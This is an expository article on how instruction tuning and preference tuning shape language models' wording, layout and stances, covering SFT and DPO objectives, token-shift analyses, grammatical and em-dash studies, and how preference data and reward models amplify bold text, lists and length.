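# Telling style and format biases apart from value biases in instruction-tuned and preference-tuned language models

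## Training stages, and what counts as style and as value

A large language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, to produce a *base model*. All later training that turns the base model into a chat assistant is *post-training*. Post-training changes how the model writes, including the length, layout, tone and stock phrases of its answers. It can also change what the answers favour, such as one side of a contested political question, or safety over freedom where the two conflict. Here, a *bias* is any systematic tendency in how the model writes or in what its answers favour, whether or not anyone would consider it a fault.

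Telling the two kinds apart is awkward because both come in through the same few training objectives.

### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy (an example from Lambert's 2025 textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Each training stage that turns a base model into an assistant produces a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model.

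| Stage | Data | What the training optimises | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, code | Probability of the next token | Base model |
| Instruction tuning, by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Prompts with example answers | Probability of the example answer, given the prompt | SFT checkpoint |
| Preference tuning, by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), direct preference optimisation (DPO) or similar | Prompts with a chosen and a rejected answer | Preference for the chosen kind of answer, with a pull back towards the starting model | Preference-tuned checkpoint |
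| Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards | Prompts whose answers a program can check | Share of answers that pass the check | Often the final model |

Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates these stages. For instruction tuning, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used about 940,000 prompts, with answers from people or from strong models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. For preference tuning, they sampled four answers to each prompt, mostly from a pool of 22 models, and had GPT-4o score each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean score became the chosen one, and a random lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. In the last stage, the model received a fixed reward for a correct maths answer or for meeting a checkable instruction, such as a set number of paragraphs.

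The stages are less distinct in practice than in a table. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, after the main pretraining, that deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning, so the base model had already been trained on some assistant-like text before post-training began. The order of the stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), a stage-by-stage study of open models, lists SFT, then DPO, then RL for OLMo 2, RL before DPO for Apertus 1.5, and no SFT for one variant of Olmo 3. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), commercial developers rarely run the pipeline only once, and they keep revising the preference data and the reward models. A claim about what "the preference stage" does is therefore a claim about a particular training recipe.

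### What the objectives reward

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that answer. Instruction tuning minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. This is the pretraining loss applied to different text, as Lambert points out, except that developers leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum. The loss is lowest when the model's distribution over answers matches that of the demonstrations. If 80% of the demonstrated answers to policy questions use bullet points, a model that fits them perfectly will use bullet points 80% of the time. If 80% of them come down in favour of regulation, so will the model's. No term in the formula treats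 those two percentages differently, and the people who assembled the demonstrations may have intended neither.

Preference tuning starts from an account of how someone chooses between two answers. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that only the difference between scores matters:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

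Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives 73%. In the older recipe, developers fit a *reward model* to the preference pairs, so that it gives chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones. They then use PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to raise the scores of the language model's own answers. A penalty keeps the model close to a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT checkpoint:

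$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on the known exact solution to this problem:

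$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big) \ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The ideal tuned model is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its score. The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one.

DPO comes from turning this equation round. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. When this goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, $Z(x)$ drops out, because it is the same for both answers to a prompt. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, with no separate reward model. It uses the log-ratio of an answer's probabilities under the model in training and under the reference model, multiplied by $\beta$:

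$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on a single pair is

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

and training minimises the average of this over all the pairs.

The gradient of this loss raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

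Style and value enter these formulas in the same way. Suppose an answer scores $a$ points for being a list plus $b$ points for supporting some policy. The closed form then multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{a/\beta}$ and the odds of support by $e^{b/\beta}$, if the two features are independent in the reference model. For example, suppose $a=1$, $b=0$ and $\beta=0.5$, so that raters pick the list 73% of the time and are indifferent to the stance. If the reference model writes lists in 20% of its answers, the tuned model writes them in 65% and supports the policy as often as before.

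A pure style preference for lists can shift a model's positions if lists and support for the policy are correlated in the reference model. If 80% of its lists and 50% of its prose answers support the policy, training on this preference raises overall support from 56% to 69%, even though no rater rewarded support.

The algebra also limits what preference tuning can learn. The tuning reinforces whatever distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones, but any feature that both answers in a pair share adds the same amount to both scores and cancels. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that two reward functions that differ only by a term depending on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal model. A set of pairs in which both answers always support the policy therefore carries no signal about support. Instruction tuning on the same answers would teach the model to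 support the policy, because it copies whatever the demonstrations share.

Developers can write a distinction between style and value into the training objective, and they sometimes do this for length. Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 with a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, because both people and models tend to favour longer answers. Stance has no comparable count, so it can't be corrected in the same way.

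### An editing test

The training objectives don't separate style from value, so the distinction has to come from the text. A feature of an answer is style if an editor could remove it without changing what the answer endorses, recommends or prioritizes, and value if removing it would change any of these. A *style bias* is then a systematic tendency in wording, length, layout or tone that an editor could remove in this way, and a *value bias* is a systematic tendency in what the answers endorse, recommend or prioritize.

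Consider the question of whether a city should ban cars from its centre, with four answers invented for the purpose.

> *Answer A (invented).* Yes, it should. The air would be cleaner and the streets safer, and these gains outweigh the trouble for drivers and shops.

> *Answer B (invented).* Yes, it should.
> - The air would be cleaner.
> - The streets would be safer.
> - These gains outweigh the trouble for drivers and shops.

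> *Answer C (invented).* No, it should not. The air would be cleaner and the streets safer, but these gains do not outweigh the trouble for drivers and shops.

> *Answer D (invented).* No, it should not.
> - The air would be cleaner.
> - The streets would be safer.
> - These gains do not outweigh the trouble for drivers and shops.

A and B differ only in layout, and an editor could turn either into the other without changing the recommendation. A and C differ only in stance, and by just five words, so the number of tokens training has changed is a poor guide to whether it has changed any values. A and D differ in both layout and stance. If a rater chooses A over D, the choice doesn't show whether the rater liked the ban or disliked the bullet points, and training on it strengthens both A's stance and its layout. Comparing A with B, and A with C, would separate the two. When matched answers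 like these aren't available, analysts use *style control*, a statistical adjustment for measured features such as length and formatting.

The test applies to the content of the edited answer, whatever the editor meant to do. Someone reformatting A as a list might easily drop the last bullet point, which would look like tidying. The answer would still be yes, but it would no longer weigh the gains against the trouble for drivers and shops, so the edit would have removed a priority as well as changed the format.

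A value is also different from a yes-or-no stance. An answer that backed the ban because shops would gain customers would share A's stance but rest on quite different priorities. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's value on a topic as the average probability that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on that topic, across many prompts and several samples of each. This measure is countable and easy to follow through training, but it would group the argument about shops with A. Averaging is still necessary because a single answer can show a feature but not a bias, which is a pattern over many answers. Some features, especially refusals, are hard to classify with the test because the manner of the answer is part of what it commits to.

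### Whose preference

The word "preference" has three senses in this literature, and arguments about values often slide from one to another.

The pairs record the raters' preference, which the Bradley-Terry model assumes comes from a hidden score. A rater who opposes the car ban may well choose A, which supports it, over a muddled case against it, so choosing a pro-ban answer doesn't show that the rater supports the ban. The rater can also be a model, as in Tülu 3, which used GPT-4o. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that feedback from a model may carry over that model's biases.

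The reward model estimates the raters' preferences from a finite set of pairs, and Lambert calls it a proxy. If longer answers usually won in those pairs, the reward model may give longer answers higher scores even when the raters would not have liked the extra length. In DPO, the scaled log-ratio $s_\theta(x,y)$ replaces the reward model's score, and Rafailov and colleagues call it an implicit reward.

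The finished model's expressed preference is the stance its answers support when people ask it. By the closed form, this depends on the reference model as much as on the reward. An answer that tuning has made ten times more likely is still rare if the reference model gave it a probability of one in ten thousand. Measuring what users see therefore requires checking how often the model expresses a stance, because a high reward doesn't guarantee that the stance is common.

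### Three hypotheses

The names of the stages suggest that instruction tuning sets the form of a model's answers and preference tuning sets their values. If this *simple hypothesis* is right, layout and wording should change sharply between the base model and the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint and then settle, while positions on contested questions should hold steady until preference tuning begins.

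Its claim about form looks doubtful. Lambert says that instruction tuning teaches formatting, but he also describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style. He prints two answers from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 to a question about what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The SFT checkpoint wrote four paragraphs of plain prose, while the DPO checkpoint gave much the same information at greater length, in numbered lists with bold headings. One prompt cannot show how often this happens, but in this case form did change after instruction tuning.

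A rival view, the *instruction-tuning hypothesis*, holds that instruction tuning sets both form and values, and that preference tuning mostly refines them. The main evidence about values comes from Bhatia and colleagues, who trained base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They found that SFT generally set the models' stances and that preference tuning on two widely used public datasets rarely changed them afterward.

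The same study also supports a *data hypothesis*, which holds that what changes depends on the contents of the training data rather than the training stage. In those two datasets, the chosen and rejected answers differed mostly in style and hardly at all in stance, so under the Bradley-Terry formula they provided little training signal about stance. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs whose two answers took opposite sides, DPO moved the models' positions. PPO on the same pairs barely changed the positions the models had after SFT, which the researchers attribute to the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

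So the strictest form of the data hypothesis cannot be right. The cancellation of shared features also counts against it, because the same answers can teach a stance when used as demonstrations but teach nothing about it when matched in pairs that share the stance. A more defensible version is that the data determine what a model learns, within limits set by what each objective can extract from them and how strongly the reference model constrains training. Separating this version from the instruction-tuning hypothesis requires experiments that vary the data while holding the stage fixed, because ordinary pipelines change both together.

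## How instruction tuning changes wording and layout

SFT trains a model to imitate whatever its demonstrations have in common, so it could pass on views as well as habits of wording. Researchers have studied what it passes on in practice by comparing base models with tuned ones. They check where the two would choose different tokens, and count grammatical features and punctuation in the text each writes. The token comparisons are better known, but they don't fully support the conclusion several authors have drawn from them, that tuning changes little except style.

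### Ranking the tuned model's tokens

The method comes from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They studied *token distribution shift*, the difference between two checkpoints' next-token probabilities at each position in a text. Their procedure has four steps.

1. The tuned model receives a question $q$ and writes an answer $o_1, o_2, \dots$ by greedy decoding, which means that it always takes its most probable token.
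2. At each position $t$, the base model receives the question together with the tuned model's answer up to that point, and gives a probability to every possible next token.
3. The analyst sorts these tokens by probability and looks up where the tuned model's choice stands:
$$\eta_t = \text{rank of } o_t \text{ under } P_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}).$$
4. A position is *unshifted* if $\eta_t = 1$, *marginal* if $\eta_t$ is 2 or 3, and *shifted* if $\eta_t$ is greater than 3.

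Lin and colleagues ran this on 1,000 prompts, using Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the base model and Llama-2-Chat as the tuned model. On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. They also compared Llama 2 with Vicuna, and the base version of Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. They put the shifted share across the three pairs at 5% to 7%, slightly below the 7.8% implied by the Llama-2-Chat averages.

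The shifted tokens were similar across model pairs. Many of them open an answer politely ("Thank", "Hello", "Great") or introduce a contrast ("However", "Instead"). Others set up the layout, such as "Here" in "Here are some" and the "1" that begins a numbered list. Others appear in warnings and refusals, such as "sorry", "cannot" and the first part of "apologize". Factual content mostly appeared at unshifted positions. In one answer about the Chihuahua, the base model's top choices already included the breed's name and the details of its weight and length.

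The shifts between the base and tuned models also shrank later in an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's tokens had an average rank better than five in the base model's predictions. Towards the end of an answer, the base model could give the tuned model's token a probability close to 1.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues took these results as direct support for the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2023. ("Alignment" in this literature often just means post-training.) According to the hypothesis, a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and tuning teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with users. Zhou and colleagues' own evidence was indirect. They fine-tuned a model, LIMA, on only 1,000 examples, and it still answered well.

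If tuning adds only a manner of answering, a prompt should be able to add it too. Lin and colleagues tested this by giving base models a fixed prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and as few as three example answers. The examples first acknowledge the question, then list detailed points and end with a summary that includes safety disclaimers. On a test of 1,000 instructions, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-Instruct and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat in ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety.

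Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tried to reproduce the answers of particular tuned models without any training. In some versions, they prompted the base model with the tuned model's answers to the questions most similar to the new one, along with hints about the content of the answer they wanted. With these prompts, the base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral wrote answers that were as similar to the tuned models' answers as those were to one another.

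Lake and colleagues argue that if a prompt can consistently bring out a capacity, the model already has it. This is reasonable for capacities, but a bias is a tendency, and a model can gain one without gaining any new ability. For example, a base model may be able to argue for or against a car ban, depending on the prompt, and lean neither way on its own. If tuning makes it argue for the ban nine times in ten, it has gained a value bias, even though it could already make every argument it uses.

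The prompts in these experiments also conveyed more than style. URIAL's examples included safety disclaimers, and Lake and colleagues' prompts included whole answers by the tuned model, so the base model could have copied values from them as well as tone and layout. The experiments show that a base model can imitate an assistant when its prompt includes examples of an assistant's answers, but they don't show whether a tuned model differs from its base model only in style.

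### Stance changes that the token counts miss

In the token-ranking method, the base model continues an answer that the tuned model has begun, rather than writing its own. A few early tokens can determine the position that the rest of the answer expresses.

Tuning can reverse a model's usual stance without producing a single shifted token position. In the earlier example of whether a city should ban cars from its centre, a base model might begin with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 35% of the time, while the tuned model begins with "No" 90% of the time. Under greedy decoding, the tuned model answers "No" and argues against the ban. The base model ranks "No" second, so that position counts as marginal. The rest of the answer follows from "No", so the base model may well rank every remaining token first.

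Ranks can also miss a change in how often a model takes a side. If the base model begins with "Yes" 55% of the time and the tuned model 99% of the time, "Yes" is the top choice of both and the position counts as unshifted, even though opposition to the ban has almost disappeared. Lin and colleagues also reported the Kullback-Leibler divergence at each position, which would register both changes, but they averaged it over a general set of instructions, probably few of which involve a contested question.

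The shifts shrink over the course of an answer, which fits either interpretation. Tuning may change little beyond the opening pleasantries, or the opening may set the direction of the whole answer, which the base model would then continue in the same way.

*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) provides evidence that a few tokens can have a large effect. The paper repeats the ranking analysis with larger models from the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 families and with OLMo, and finds that base models tend to give their top token a low probability at the positions where tuned models' predictions differ from theirs. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on school maths problems, flagging every position where the base model's top token had a probability below 50% caught over 80% of the shifted positions while flagging only 11% of all positions.

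Fei and colleagues then had a large base model write, with a much smaller tuned model supplying a word wherever the base model's confidence fell below a threshold. The small model supplied roughly a tenth of the text. One question was how many children didn't make a basketball team if 43 tried out and 26 were called back. The base model alone answered 21. With the small model contributing phrases such as "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's", it worked through the steps and reached 17. On a task that involves joining the last letters of several words, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 6.7% alone and the small tuned model 4.7%, but together they scored 86%.

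Some of that improvement may come from getting the base model to attempt the task at all, which is more a matter of following instructions than of reasoning. Either way, a small share of the words changed the outcome. GPT-4o, acting as judge, also rated the combined models about as highly as fully tuned ones on safety-critical prompts. The few words from the small tuned model were apparently enough to carry over its caution as well as its tone.

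Lin and colleagues apply the label "stylistic" to both safety disclaimers and greetings, but the two differ under the editing test. Deleting "Thank you for asking!" from an answer about fasting doesn't change its advice, whereas deleting "However, you should see a doctor before trying this" removes a recommendation. If such disclaimers count as values, the same data show that tuning changes both style and values.

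Lake and colleagues also found a change of stance. They asked Llama 2 and Llama-2-Chat 434 short questions on controversial topics, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4 sort the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, while Llama-2-Chat mostly presented both sides. Average length also rose from 37 words to 412. Tuning may have taught even-handedness directly, or it may have taught length, which gives an answer more room for a second side. The result doesn't show which happened, but the answers changed in more than style either way.

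### Token shifts after SFT and after reinforcement learning

Most of these comparisons are between a base model and a finished assistant. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) applied the same ranking method to two kinds of training separately. They rewrote competitive-programming problems as exam questions in ordinary language and trained models on them with either SFT or GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces the better-scoring ones. The score came mainly from checking the final answer, so this was RL with verifiable rewards, not preference tuning.

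| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

SFT shifted more than twenty times as many positions as GRPO. One likely reason is that SFT trains a model on text that someone else wrote, including tokens the model would seldom produce, whereas GRPO trains it on answers it has just sampled and so mostly strengthens tokens that were already likely. The paper's standard SFT runs also lasted about 1,500 steps, compared with 190 for GRPO, and used a learning rate five times as high, which may explain some of the gap.

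SFT and GRPO also shifted different words. The words that shifted after SFT included "requested", "allowed", "algorithm" and "grid", and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model had picked up the surface phrasing of its training data. The few words that shifted after GRPO, such as "count", "sum" and "operation", were more closely related to calculation. The two groups are less distinct than Zhang and colleagues suggest, because "grid" and "algorithm" can be as much a part of solving a puzzle as "sum" is.

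The SFT figures are close to those that Lin and colleagues found for chat models, but the words involved are puzzle vocabulary rather than "Thank" and "Hello". This fits the data hypothesis, since in each case the model seems to have moved towards the wording of its demonstrations. The results do not show what SFT would do to a freshly pretrained model, because the paper's "base" models are only the starting points of its experiments, and at least one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, had already learned to reason from another model's output. The experiment also provides little evidence about values, since it covers maths and puzzles.

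### Grammar

Grammatical habits are a clearer test of style, because an editor can nearly always rewrite them without changing what an answer endorses. Two constructions come up repeatedly. A present participial clause adds an action with an "-ing" verb, as in "The council closed the road, *improving* air quality". A nominalisation turns a verb or an adjective into a noun, as in "the *improvement* of air quality".

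*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compares human texts with texts by seven instruction-tuned open models from the Apertus, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The texts cover five *registers*, or varieties of language suited to a situation: spoken conversation, introductions to academic papers, how-to articles, short stories and BBC news. Each prompt described the situation and topic of a human text without quoting it. The researchers counted 67 grammatical and lexical features, from a list the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988, in 600 texts per register.

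The study compared whole profiles of features using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero only when two distributions are the same. Between two samples of human writing, the squared distance stayed below about 0.0025. Every model's writing was further than that from human writing in every register, especially in conversation. All the models used more participial clauses and nominalisations than people did in all five registers, except for the two Qwen models when writing stories. The models also used longer words throughout and, with a few exceptions for stories, more adjectives before nouns and fewer past-tense verbs.

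These figures can't show that tuning caused the difference, because Nieth and colleagues tested no base models, which tend not to follow instructions. As evidence that tuning is the cause, they rely partly on Reinhart and colleagues (2025), who also found heavy use of participial clauses and nominalisations. Reinhart and colleagues had models continue a passage of human writing, which base models can do, and the base version of Llama came much closer to the human texts than the tuned version did. Nieth and colleagues also found that Apertus, with about 4 million instruction-tuning examples, was closer to human writing in four of the five registers than Llama 3.3, with over 10 million. This is weak evidence about the effect of the amount of tuning, because the two models differ in many other ways.

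In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) also had models continue human passages, giving 16 models the first 500 words of texts from BE21, a corpus of contemporary British English. They compared each continuation with what the human author had written next, using Biber's six dimensions, each of which combines features that tend to occur together. One dimension runs from involved, conversational language to dense, informational language, and another from narrative to non-narrative. They divided a model's average shift on each dimension by the standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts, because human authors' style also changes within a text.

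The base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, came closest to the human texts. Its overall shift was comparable to the difference between two halves of the same human text. The older base model davinci-002 also did well, especially on the dimension that measures how much a text relies on the reader's knowledge of the situation. Most other models failed on that dimension. Most models moved towards explicit reference on it, and towards informational language on the first dimension. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some passages, giving them all nearly the same stylistic profile regardless of the original.

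Some of the apparent effect of tuning in Milička and colleagues' comparison may come from the prompts. The base models continued the passage without instructions, but the tuned models needed a short system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the text, telling them to continue in the same manner and style. A system prompt can itself change style a great deal. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt that ChatGPT had used, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own under the short prompt. Finding prompts that are fair to both kinds of model is a general difficulty in such research.

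The result may not hold for other languages either. In tests using the Czech corpus Koditex, neither davinci-002 nor the base version of Llama 3.1 produced usable text. The tuned model Claude 3 Opus scored best in Czech, but its text was about as far from human style as that of the worst-scoring models in English.

*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) shows how easily length can distort even a grammatical measure. Eberstadt examined how often a reply reuses the grammar of the turn before it, using 707 conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English dialogues, in which models had replaced one of the speakers. A parser broke each turn into grammatical rules, such as one that builds a noun phrase from an article and a noun, and Eberstadt checked which rules from the human turn appeared again in the reply. The study compared eight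 pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model supplied replies at 1,901 matched positions.

Tuned models reused more of the previous speaker's grammatical rules than base models did in all eight pairs, and their odds of reusing any given rule were 1.56 times as high. This overlap is not simple evidence that tuning teaches a model to mirror the user, because the tuned models' replies also shared more rules with unrelated turns from other conversations. Their replies contained a wider variety of grammatical structure, which makes them more likely to match any text. When Eberstadt held the number of distinct rules in the reply constant, the odds ratio fell to 0.60, so the tuned models reused less for the same amount of structure. The adjusted figure describes the replies but does not isolate a cause, because the model generates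 that structure as part of its reply.

### Em dashes

Tuned models differ widely in how often they use em dashes, which many readers treat as a sign of machine writing. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, tested twelve tuned models on essays of about 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09, and Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so GPT-4.1's rate was within the human range.

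Freeburg also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning. The base model used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and the tuned model used 0.00. These rates come from ten samples. If each ran to the full 1,000 words, the base model produced about five em dashes in total.

Chance could explain why the base model used five em dashes and the tuned model used none, depending on how the five were spread across essays. If em dashes occurred independently, a model with the base model's rate would produce none in 10,000 words less than 1% of the time, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. But em dashes tend to cluster, because a writer who uses one often uses several. If all five came from a single essay, and one essay in ten is like that, ten new essays would contain no em dashes about 35% of the time. The tuned model's zero is fairly reliable, since the larger Llama 3.3 also produced none.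 The base model's rate is much less certain, and it comes from a single small model.

Freeburg attributes the drop to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older form of preference tuning. The comparison can't establish this, because SFT on demonstrations without em dashes would also reduce the count to zero. The base model's ten samples also contained 28 items of Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, so it already used some of the layout that people associate with assistants.

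### Which comparisons isolate instruction tuning

To attribute a change to instruction tuning, a study needs a checkpoint from just before that stage and one from just after it. Few of the studies above have both.

| Study | Models compared | Training that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Llama 2 and Vicuna; Mistral and Mistral-Instruct | SFT only |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama 2 and Llama-2-Chat | SFT and RLHF |
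| Lake and colleagues, on stance | Llama 2 and Llama-2-Chat | SFT and RLHF |
| Zhang and colleagues | A starting model and its SFT or GRPO version | One stage each, with earlier post-training in at least one starting model |
| Fei and colleagues | Base and finished Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo | All post-training |
| Milička and colleagues | Base and finished Llama 3.1, among others | All post-training, plus a different prompt |
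| Eberstadt | Eight base and finished pairs | All post-training |
| Freeburg | Base and finished Llama 3.1 8B | All post-training |
| Nieth and colleagues | Tuned models and human writers | No base model tested |

The grammatical studies are good evidence that post-training as a whole moves a model's prose away from ordinary human writing, at least in English, but they don't show which stage is responsible. Two of the models Lin and colleagues studied, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, started from the same base model, but only Llama-2-Chat went through RLHF. The two still had similar shares of shifted tokens, and the words that shifted most often were also similar. SFT alone can apparently produce much of an assistant's typical phrasing and list-making. Preference tuning may still change how often a model uses them, which ranks measure poorly.

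Even comparing a base model with its SFT-only version doesn't show where the style first came from. Developers often take demonstrations from existing assistants, as Tülu 3 did with GPT-4o, and those assistants have usually been preference-tuned. A model that imitates them can pick up habits that raters rewarded in another model, without training on preference data itself.

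## How preference tuning rewards length, formatting and tone

A model trained to copy an assistant's answers may also learn habits that raters rewarded in that assistant. The raters, who may be people or models, compare two answers and choose the better one. If they slightly prefer some layout, that preference can grow at each later step, in the preference pairs, the reward model and the tuned model.

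### From raters to preference pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that chosen answers were longer on average than rejected ones in all four preference datasets they compared. In the dataset from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, the chosen answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. People and GPT-4 both favoured bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, such as opening with "Sure", and GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but people did not.

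The differences were smaller in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored each answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following before the totals were compared. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring these qualities separately reduces the effect of format on the result. Tülu 3's developers used the same four criteria.

Averages like these can't show that anyone chose an answer for its length, because better answers may also tend to be longer. So the researchers also built pairs that differed in only one pattern. For bold text, for example, they took answers that contained it, removed the bold, and had a judge compare the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each pattern. A judge with no preference for bold would pick the bold version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked the bold version 89.5% of the time, the version with emojis 87% of the time, and the version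 with lists 76% of the time.

Formatting could outweigh content. In one case, two answers correctly worked out the length of a building's shadow, and GPT-4 preferred the slightly more rigorous one. When the researchers put parts of the other answer in bold, GPT-4 preferred the bolded answer instead.

Preference pairs can also differ in style without raters favouring one, when the chosen and rejected answers come from different models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines such data for DPO, including pairs from OLMo 2 models. Features such as bold text and heading marks accounted for most of the structural variation between the models' outputs. The paper suggests that DPO used these features as a shortcut, which would explain why some of the tuned models did worse at maths problems. It did not test this by changing the features and retraining.

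### What the reward model learns

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They started with a version of UltraFeedback in which no answer contained the pattern under study, then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen answer had the pattern and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They trained a reward model on each mixture and measured how often it scored the version with the pattern higher.

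| Share of added pairs | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested alone | 79.5% |

When list-favouring pairs made up 0.7% of the training data (a few hundred pairs), the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. A share of 0.14% was enough to produce most of that rise. With 200 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so the rise from 51% is clear, but the differences between the figures from 71.5% to 79.5% are uncertain.

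A few biased pairs probably have such a large effect because no other data counteracts them. The filtered data contained no lists, so the added pairs were the only evidence about them, and the two responses in each pair differed only in the list. In ordinary data, lists appear in both preferred and rejected responses, so a few hundred biased pairs would be mixed with thousands of others. The experiment therefore measures how easily a reward model learns a bias when no other data contradicts it, and a typical dataset may need more biased pairs to produce the same effect.

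Publicly available reward models also had strong format preferences, but these varied by model. One scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of pairs but the emoji version higher in only 15%. Based on its implicit reward, Zephyr, a language model tuned with DPO on UltraFeedback, had no preference for lists and a slight preference against bold. Zhang and colleagues connect these differences to the models' training data, which fits the data hypothesis.

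A reward model might also favour the overall style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested this with answers from 24 models and found a weak effect. Similarity to a model's style accounted for about 1% of the variance in reward rankings on average, and 4% to 16% for some models.

### Amplification in the tuned model

Zhang and colleagues tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B using four reward models: one trained with 1.4% list data, one with 1.4% bold data, one with both patterns, and the baseline with neither. They did not tune a language model against the reward model with 0.7% list data. For each of about 59,000 prompts, the language model generated five answers, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a preference pair for DPO.

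All four tuned models used more bold and more lists than the starting model, which already used plenty of both. The reward model trained with extra bold data produced a larger increase in bold. The baseline reward model also increased both, even though its preference for lists was only 51% when nothing else differed. This may be because the language model's list answers were also its longer or more complete ones. Picking the most complete of five answers would then also select for lists, just as picking purely for lists can also select for a stance.

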